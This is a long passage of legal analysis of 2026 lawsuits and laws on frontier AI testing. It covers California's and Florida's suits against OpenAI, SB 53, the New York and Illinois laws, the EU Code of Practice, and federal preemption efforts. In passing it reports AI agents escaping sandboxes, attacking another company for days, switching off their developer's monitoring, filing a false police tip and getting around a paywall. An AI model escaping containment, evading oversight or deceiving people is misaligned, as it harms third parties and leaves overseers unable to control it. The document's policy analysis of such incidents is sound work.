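These are Bonta's paraphrases from the introduction to the complaint, so much will depend on what OpenAI actually wrote. The claim of constant oversight would be the easiest to disprove. If OpenAI used the word "constant" or something close to it, it would struggle to explain how its agents attacked another company for more than two days before the victim alerted it. The FTC similarly took Zoom's claim of end-to-end encryption literally.

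The claim about sandboxes is harder to assess because an escape doesn't prove that OpenAI's security was unreasonable, just as Lilly's mistaken email was not in itself the violation. If OpenAI said only that it used secure environments, the state would have to show that OpenAI's precautions were poor, and the alleged warning signs would be its best evidence. If OpenAI said that models could not get out, the escape itself would show that the statement was false.

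Each side would call experts to argue over words such as "robust" and "appropriate." OpenAI could dismiss the words as puffery, but a court might well let the claim go forward, as Judge Salas did with the claim over Wyndham's phrase "industry standard practices."

OpenAI could also argue that a description of its research methods is not a sales pitch, and so not commercial speech under the *Kasky* test. Few people choose a chatbot because of how its developer sandboxes unreleased models. But OpenAI also sells to businesses that let its agents work inside their own computer systems, and those businesses have an obvious interest in whether OpenAI can control the agents. OpenAI's argument would be stronger for a technical paper than for a page addressed to customers.

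Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". SB 53's duty to follow a framework covers only the framework a developer publishes, and breaking an unpublished policy deceives nobody. Such a policy could still be useful evidence of what precautions the company thought necessary, which is how the FTC used Lilly's written policies.

### Why the state relied on older laws

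SB 53 does not appear on the first page of the complaint or in Boone's account of the suit for the Associated Press. A state seeking SB 53's penalties would normally cite the section that provides them.

SB 53 could still enter the case through the UCL's unlawful prong. A judge would then have to decide whether OpenAI had broken its framework, but the lower UCL penalty would apply.

The first page also omits section 17500, California's false advertising law. The California Attorney General's Office cited that law alongside the UCL when it sued the carmakers Hyundai and Kia, in the caption of its *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Restitution, and Other Equitable Relief*. The UCL also covers misleading advertising, so the state gives up little except a second set of penalties. But the omission suggests that OpenAI's promises are only part of the case, and perhaps not the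 main part.

A public nuisance is roughly a condition that unreasonably harms or endangers a whole community, such as a factory leaking chemicals into a river. The usual remedy is abatement, an order to remove the danger. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance because it endangers anyone with a computer connected to the internet. To win, he would not need to show that OpenAI broke a promise or misled anyone, but he would have to prove that the danger is substantial and unreasonable. OpenAI will probably answer that it has fixed the problems behind the July attack. Bonta has tried to rebut this in advance by citing the later incidents and OpenAI's October disclosure about monitoring.

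The older laws have several advantages for the state. They allow a judge to order changes to OpenAI's testing, while SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines. They also don't require the state to show that a statement concerned catastrophic risk. SB 53 bans false statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, so OpenAI could argue that a general assurance about sandboxes did not concern disasters that kill 50 people. The state would have a decent reply, since the statute counts a model's evasion of its developer's control among the ways a catastrophe could happen. The UCL also has no equivalent of SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

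The wording of OpenAI's framework may be the most important reason. In the version in force in July, OpenAI promised only "appropriate safety mitigations" for loss of control. To prove a breach, the state would have to persuade a judge that this phrase required a better sandbox.

The choice also has a drawback. If the case stays within the UCL and nuisance law, no judge will have to decide what it means to comply with a framework, and other states that copied the duty will get no guidance on that question. The law firm Jenner & Block, in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, expected SB 53 and Bonta's enforcement to influence other jurisdictions.

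### What the state wants and how OpenAI has responded

The state asks for an injunction, abatement and civil penalties. According to Boone, Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he calls risky. Those profits would be hard to calculate, because OpenAI does not sell its tests. The state would have to show how much of the company's revenue came from testing models faster or more cheaply than was safe.

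An order to change OpenAI's testing would need to be specific. *LabMD* does not bind a California state court, but an order to use "adequate" sandboxes would be vague in the same way as the order in that case.

OpenAI has already supplied some possible terms. After the attack it announced stricter requirements on alignment, more isolated sandboxes, restricted internet access and tighter control over model weights. It also said it would spend more on monitoring its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI wrote these new commitments itself, and several are only comparative, so any improvement in isolation would satisfy "more isolated." A judge could turn that promise into a rule by requiring, for example, that no machine used for a hacking test have any route to the internet, and that a person be able to stop any test at any hour.

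OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports.

OpenAI's objection that it was singled out has some basis in fact. Four nonprofits, including the Irreplaceable Education Fund, had sued five developers four days earlier, citing reports that an Anthropic model submitted a false tip to the Philadelphia police and that another got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote count data. But the objection is a weak defense to the deception claim. If OpenAI said its testing was under constant oversight when it was not, that statement would be misleading even if competitors had similar trouble. The objection could help more against the nuisance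 claim, where a judge might compare OpenAI's precautions with what other careful developers do.

Bonta quotes OpenAI's reassurances and argues that they were false, whereas the nonprofits quote developers' warnings, such as Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, and argue that they were true. The nonprofits allege that the companies have no realistic plan to prevent harm and ask a court to stop them. Although a developer could reasonably feel that it will be sued whether it sounds confident or worried, a false reassurance is legally riskier because it can be deceptive in itself, while an honest warning is at most evidence that the company foresaw a danger.

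Bonta repeated his accusations in his weekly newsletter on November 22, writing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety" (The News International, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2026).

### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

Florida's case is about what OpenAI told ordinary users. The Florida Attorney General's Office filed its *Complaint* (2026) on June 1 in Highlands County. The office sued five OpenAI entities and Altman personally, whereas Bonta sued only the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. Florida relies mainly on its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, the state's counterpart to Section 5. It alleges that ChatGPT has helped mass shooters, encouraged vulnerable people to kill themselves, and gotten children addicted, while OpenAI told the public the product was safe.

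The attorney general, James Uthmeier, opens with a passage from OpenAI's page on parental controls, followed by the words "Not so." The complaint goes on to attack several kinds of statement:

- OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission";
- assurances to parents, in posts on LinkedIn, that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers;
- advertisements that show ChatGPT helping to run a 2,000-acre farm and a tamale business, and posts that encourage people to use it to manage their health, none of which disclose that it can make things up;
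- a claim that ChatGPT's agent "notably surpasses human performance" on realistic data science tasks;
- Altman's description of GPT-5 as a team of "Ph.D. level experts in your pocket".

A court would probably treat the first of these statements as an aspiration, as the Second Circuit treated Cigna's statements about ethics, and Altman's remark looks like puffery. The assurance to parents is the strongest evidence because it concerns a particular group of users, parents plausibly rely on it, and a child's safety is clearly material.

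The claim about data science is the easiest to check, because OpenAI must have had a test behind it. Florida's main evidence of unreliability is a study in which AI chatbots, including ChatGPT, made errors on about 45% of questions about world events. That figure covers several chatbots and only news, so it is weak evidence about data analysis or farming. Florida's comparison is much like the one the FTC made against Workado, but the FTC had tested Workado's own product on the kind of text its customers submitted.

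*Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT* lists the complaint's ten counts. Three allege unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices under the state act. A fourth alleges under the same act that breaking the federal law on children's online privacy is an unfair practice in Florida. California could similarly base a UCL claim on a violation of SB 53. The other six counts are negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance.

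The fraud count targets OpenAI's safety claims. It is harder to prove than the deception count because fraud ordinarily requires the speaker to know that a statement is false or not to care whether it is. Florida would rely on its allegation that OpenAI disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI*).

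Florida does not need SB 53's concept of catastrophic risk, and most of the harms in its complaint would fall outside that concept because they affected one person or a few people at a time. The complaint also shows the main limit of using consumer law to enforce safety testing. Uthmeier attacks promises that users saw, and a promise about how many attempts a model gets in a biology test would not appear in a consumer advertisement. By November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot, according to Boone. OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

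### What a violation could cost

SB 53 has the highest maximum penalty per violation of the three laws, but not necessarily the highest total. It allows up to $1 million per violation, 400 times the $2,500 maximum under California's UCL. Florida seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), which is a hundredth of SB 53's maximum. Florida's act reserves that penalty for willful violations, including those the company should have known were deceptive.

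The penalty depends on what a judge counts as a violation. The table below gives the maximum penalty under each law if OpenAI were found liable for ten false statements, for 80 incidents or for deceiving a million users. These figures are illustrations, and neither state has proposed them.

| What the judge counts | UCL | Florida's act | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false statements | $25,000 | $100,000 | $10 million |
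| 80 incidents | $200,000 | $800,000 | $80 million, if each one breached the framework |
| 1 million users | $2.5 billion | $10 billion | Probably not available |

Counting violations by user makes sense for a law that protects users from deception. It makes much less sense for SB 53, because a developer that skips a promised test breaks its framework once, however many customers it has. OpenAI therefore faces a much greater threat from consumer law if the state can connect a statement to a mass audience.

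Florida is better placed to do so because it alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state and that OpenAI aimed its advertisements at them. Bonta would have to show how many Californians saw what OpenAI wrote about its sandboxes, and the number may be a few thousand. At $2,500 per reader, the penalty for 5,000 readers would be $12.5 million. A judge might still count every user, as the New Mexico court apparently did with Meta, but the New Mexico judge also reduced the total by almost nine-tenths.

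The FTC could investigate the same statements under Section 5 but, as with Facebook, could collect penalties only after OpenAI had violated an earlier order. For OpenAI, the injunction California wants may matter more than any of these sums. It could affect every model the company tests, and OpenAI would have to comply with it whatever it wrote in its next framework.

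## New York, Illinois and the European Union: other ways to bind developers to their frameworks

New York and Illinois have adopted California's rule that developers must follow their own frameworks. New York also requires more detail and has created an office that can write further rules, while Illinois requires a yearly outside audit. The European Union goes further on testing, because its regulator can find a developer's tests too weak even if the developer ran every test it promised. The Trump administration has tried to stop states from regulating AI, but Congress has not agreed on a federal law to replace theirs.

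| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028, for frameworks and audits | Enforcement since August 2, 2026 |
| Must the developer follow its framework? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it signed the Code of Practice |
| Minimum content | How it "approaches" ten subjects | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten | Set measures, including some on elicitation |
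| Outside check | None | None | Yearly audit of compliance | Regulator's review, and usually outside evaluators |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### New York: more detail and an office to write rules

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began as a much stricter bill. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The bill defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage.

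Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, but only after legislators agreed to rewrite it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed the new version on March 27, 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It has no ban on unreasonable risk and no audit requirement. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) attributes the lack of an audit requirement to months of negotiation under heavy industry influence.

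The final text of the RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), follows SB 53 closely. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, called the remaining differences minor but meaningful. The most important difference for testing is that New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each of the ten subjects. A developer that promises only "appropriate evaluations" can argue in California that it has described its approach, but it would have a harder time arguing in New York that it has given any detail.

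A developer could still comply with New York law by publishing a detailed description of a poor test and running the test exactly as described. For example, it could write that it asks its model each biology question once, without tools, and records the answer.

New York's rule could still affect developers' obligations in California. OpenAI designed its Frontier Governance Framework to align with the California, New York and Illinois laws, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. If a developer uses one document everywhere and adds detail to satisfy New York, the added detail becomes binding under SB 53 too. The developer could avoid this by publishing a separate New York framework, but it would have to explain why it describes its tests more fully in New York than elsewhere.

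New York also created an office within its Department of Financial Services to administer the law. Large developers must file a disclosure statement with the office and pay its running costs. In California, by contrast, the attorney general's office told legislators that it could not absorb the cost of its new duties. But in New York only the attorney general can sue for breach of a framework, and the attorney general's office receives none of the developers' fees.

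New York copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, so an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026 would probably fall outside it as well. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, but the shorter deadline applies only to events that meet the definition. The office may adopt rules, including additional reporting requirements, so it could try to require reports of such attacks without new legislation. A developer might object that the legislature had already decided which incidents developers must report, and a court might agree.

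New York also has higher penalties for repeat violations, with a maximum of $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each subsequent one. If a developer skipped a promised test for three models and a court counted one violation per model, the maximum would be $7 million in New York and $3 million in California. But if the court counted a violation as "subsequent" only after an earlier judgment, New York's maximum would also be $3 million.

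### Illinois: an auditor who checks compliance

Illinois is the only state that requires an audit. It enacted its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, in July 2026. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed in May, sets out how the audit works. Each year a large developer must hire a third party with expertise in the safety of frontier models. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor can see all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. It then writes a report that covers:

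- whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out its commitments;
- the auditor's methods and the information it reviewed.

The developer must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and send that copy to the attorney general. Failing to have the audit done is itself a violation.

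Illinois's audit requirement fills one of the biggest gaps in SB 53. An auditor will look for tests that a developer skipped, whereas California has to rely on whistleblowers, journalists or a subpoena to learn about them.

Timing weakens the audit. If a developer skips a test in February and its auditor arrives in December, the public may not learn of it for almost a year, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor that wants next year's contract has some reason to be lenient.

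A more basic limit is that the auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework, not whether the framework is any good. The law firm Akerman compared the Illinois law to federal securities laws, which make companies disclose information and leave investors to judge it. An auditor might report that a developer gave its model 10 attempts at each question, as promised, without having to mention that 100 would have been a much better test.

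Vague wording would raise that question for the auditor anyway. To decide whether a developer had run "appropriate evaluations", the auditor would have to judge what was appropriate. It might instead accept any explanation that sounded reasonable, which would be easier and less likely to upset the client.

### The European Union: a minimum standard for testing

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the three states. Developers must evaluate these models using state-of-the-art methods.

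The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other means that it does.

As in California, the company writes its own framework and must carry it out. But a signatory also accepts measures that apply whatever its framework contains. Under the Code:

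- Testers must elicit a model's abilities with at least state-of-the-art methods and minimize the risk of underestimating them.
- They must match the resources of the people who might misuse the model, and the tools it will have in actual use.
- Evaluation teams must be qualified and have enough time, computing power and access to the model.
- Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one that is already known to be safe or the company cannot find anyone qualified.

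The Code also requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. xAI's public framework lists no tiers and would be hard to defend under this measure. But signatories give the European Commission's AI Office a fuller version of their frameworks than they publish, and xAI may have set out its tiers in that version.

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, restrict the model's sale in Europe and impose fines. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times the maximum California could seek for a single violation.

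### What review for adequacy adds

Suppose a developer promises to ask its model each question about making a pathogen 10 times, without search tools, and does so. The model never gives a usable answer, and the developer publishes that result accurately. The attorneys general of California, New York and Illinois would have no case, because the developer kept its promise and told the truth. The European Commission could still object that people who want to make a pathogen have search tools and can try more than 10 times, and that other leading developers test under those conditions.

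A reviewer assessing adequacy therefore asks whether the test was good enough to support the developer's conclusion. METR asked much the same question about Anthropic's risk report, and did not need to find a broken promise to call the report inadequate.

Reviewing frameworks for adequacy also makes vague promises less useful to developers. Under SB 53, a developer lowers its legal risk by replacing a promise of "100 attempts" with one of "appropriate evaluations". In Europe it gains much less by doing so, because the Code's measures on elicitation apply either way. It also has less reason to avoid specific promises, since a rival that promises less must meet the same minimum.

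The drawback is that somebody has to decide what "state of the art" means, and developers, outside evaluators and regulators may disagree, much as experts do over "reasonable" security. The Commission can reduce the problem by telling a company what it expects before fining it, but it needs enough skilled staff to do that well. A state attorney general's office would probably find it harder to judge whether a company's practices are state of the art than to check whether the company ran a test it had promised.

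Legislators also risk writing the wrong standard into law. The American Enterprise Institute argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against a law that names particular tests, which might be useless in a year, but a weaker one against the European approach, which refers to the state of the art and so lets the standard change as methods improve. This flexibility leaves developers somewhat uncertain whether their tests will be good enough.

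Before SB 53 took effect, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued for a minimum standard in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025). It said a company could in effect announce that it does "essentially nothing" about catastrophic risk and still comply. This slightly overstates the problem, because a statement that a company does nothing is hardly a "protocol". The group considered the RAISE Act a better model because that bill required reasonable safety protocols, but within five months New York had replaced it with a law much like California's.

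### Proposals to change SB 53

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had not supported until after Newsom signed it. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI was the first major AI lab to ask for changes to the law. The request came a month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI defined such an incident as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

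This definition would cover the July attack without requiring that anyone be injured. But it is limited to harm to third parties, so it would not cover agents that switch off OpenAI's own monitoring. The proposal also would not change the rules on frameworks, so a developer could still promise "appropriate evaluations", and no auditor would check them.

If OpenAI had added a promise to monitor models during training to its own framework, SB 53 would have made that promise enforceable without new legislation. A new law would also bind its competitors, which is a legitimate reason to want one. But OpenAI did not say whether it would monitor its models this way if the amendments failed.

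Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had criticized OpenAI over GPT-5.3-Codex, welcomed the request. He thought policymakers were still surprised that a model could be dangerous before its release, and that it helped to have OpenAI say so. He found the company's account of its support for SB 53 "a little funny". The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and according to Politico it was unclear whether there was time to pass the requested measure.

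On December 4, California state senator Josh Becker announced a more ambitious bill in *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers*. He described its aims as greater transparency, accountability, and safeguards against rapidly escalating AI capabilities. The bill's effect on testing will depend on whether it requires an independent party to verify what developers report. That requirement would restore part of the audit that the legislature removed from SB 53 in 2025, and it could go beyond the Illinois version if the verifier also had to judge the quality of the evidence.

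The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* report, published in November, also treats SB 53 as a first step. It recommends that California build up its capacity to evaluate models, make sure that developers report enough about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research.

### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress can override, or preempt, state AI laws by passing a federal statute. It has tried several times. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from a larger bill a provision restricting state AI laws, and House Republicans later gave up on adding a moratorium to the annual defense bill, according to DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*.

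President Trump then signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order argues that 50 different sets of rules would slow innovation and burden start-ups in particular, according to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*. An executive order cannot repeal state laws, so this one told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the FTC to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.

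The FTC's part in this poses little threat to SB 53. The theory is that a state forces a company to deceive its customers by requiring its model to give less accurate answers. SB 53 does not regulate a model's answers, and the FTC could hardly call it deceptive for a company to follow its own published plans. The FTC did retreat on AI in another way when it set aside its order against Rytr, eleven days after Trump signed the executive order.

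Six months later, states were regulating AI more while Congress had stalled, according to Levy's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). But KPMG warned in *State AI Safety Laws* (2026), updated in August, that the order or the White House's proposed national framework could still lead to challenges to some state laws.

The most serious attempt in Congress, the bipartisan Great American AI Act, came on June 4, 2026. According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), it would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. House Democrats rejected it within hours.

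The White House preferred voluntary measures. In August it finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the document was still unpublished. Until it is published, outsiders can't tell whether a company meets its standard.

On September 29, Trump hosted technology executives at the White House to promote a self-regulatory pact that he called an AI "constitution". In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, Gold and Talcott (2026) noted that the pact had not been released that day and raised questions about enforcement.

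A company that publicly promised to follow the pact and didn't could still face a deception charge. But the regulator would again have to show that the promise mattered to customers, so replacing the state laws with the pact would make enforcement harder. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026), Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, makes the broader case against relying on companies to regulate themselves.

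### The case for and against a single national standard

Supporters of preemption argue that AI models cross state lines and that companies should not have to satisfy many legislatures. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a federal law is worthwhile only if it overrides state laws, because a patchwork is "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" (Londono (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*). Adam Thierer told Congress that California and New York should not set policy for the whole country, and that conflicting state rules would hurt the United States in its competition with China (*Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* adds that safety requires clear and consistent national standards.

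State legislatures have introduced nearly 1,200 AI bills and enacted about 150, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026). The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* counts 276 laws, but it includes budgets that fund AI research and bans on AI-generated child abuse material. Most of these laws do not address how a developer such as OpenAI tests whether a model could help someone make biological weapons.

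The patchwork argument is fairly weak for frontier developers now. The three state laws use nearly the same definitions and cover the same ten subjects, and Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that they have effectively become a national standard. They also spare start-ups, and a large developer can cope with three similar laws. The argument would become much stronger if other states set conflicting testing requirements, such as different mandatory tests for the same risk. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* mentions bills in Michigan and Massachusetts but describes an emerging consensus around published frameworks.

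Having several enforcers also gives some protection if one loses interest. If California's attorney general decides not to pursue a developer for skipping a test, New York's could, provided the model operates there. A sole federal enforcer could drop the matter for the whole country, as the FTC did with Rytr.

The best argument for a national law is that it could do what the states have not. Congress could fund a staff of technical experts and set a minimum standard for testing, as Europe has. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes that federal agencies define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires, much as the government does for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners would work inside the companies. A developer could then no longer set its own thresholds, so the framework it wrote for itself would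 matter far less.

The details of the standard would therefore matter more than whether it is national. A federal law that required adequate testing and kept the duty to follow published commitments would be stronger than SB 53. A three-year freeze on state laws would be worth considering only if their replacement, such as audits twice a year, took effect and examined the quality of the tests. Replacing state laws with only a voluntary pact would leave the public worse protected than it is now.

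Neither outcome looks imminent. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks this could bring a federal standard but won't end the patchwork of state laws. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londoño (2026) points out that any bill would also need to survive a veto by a president who favors light regulation, and sees this as an opening for a modest compromise. A modest federal law that also overrode the states might please developers most, because it could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.
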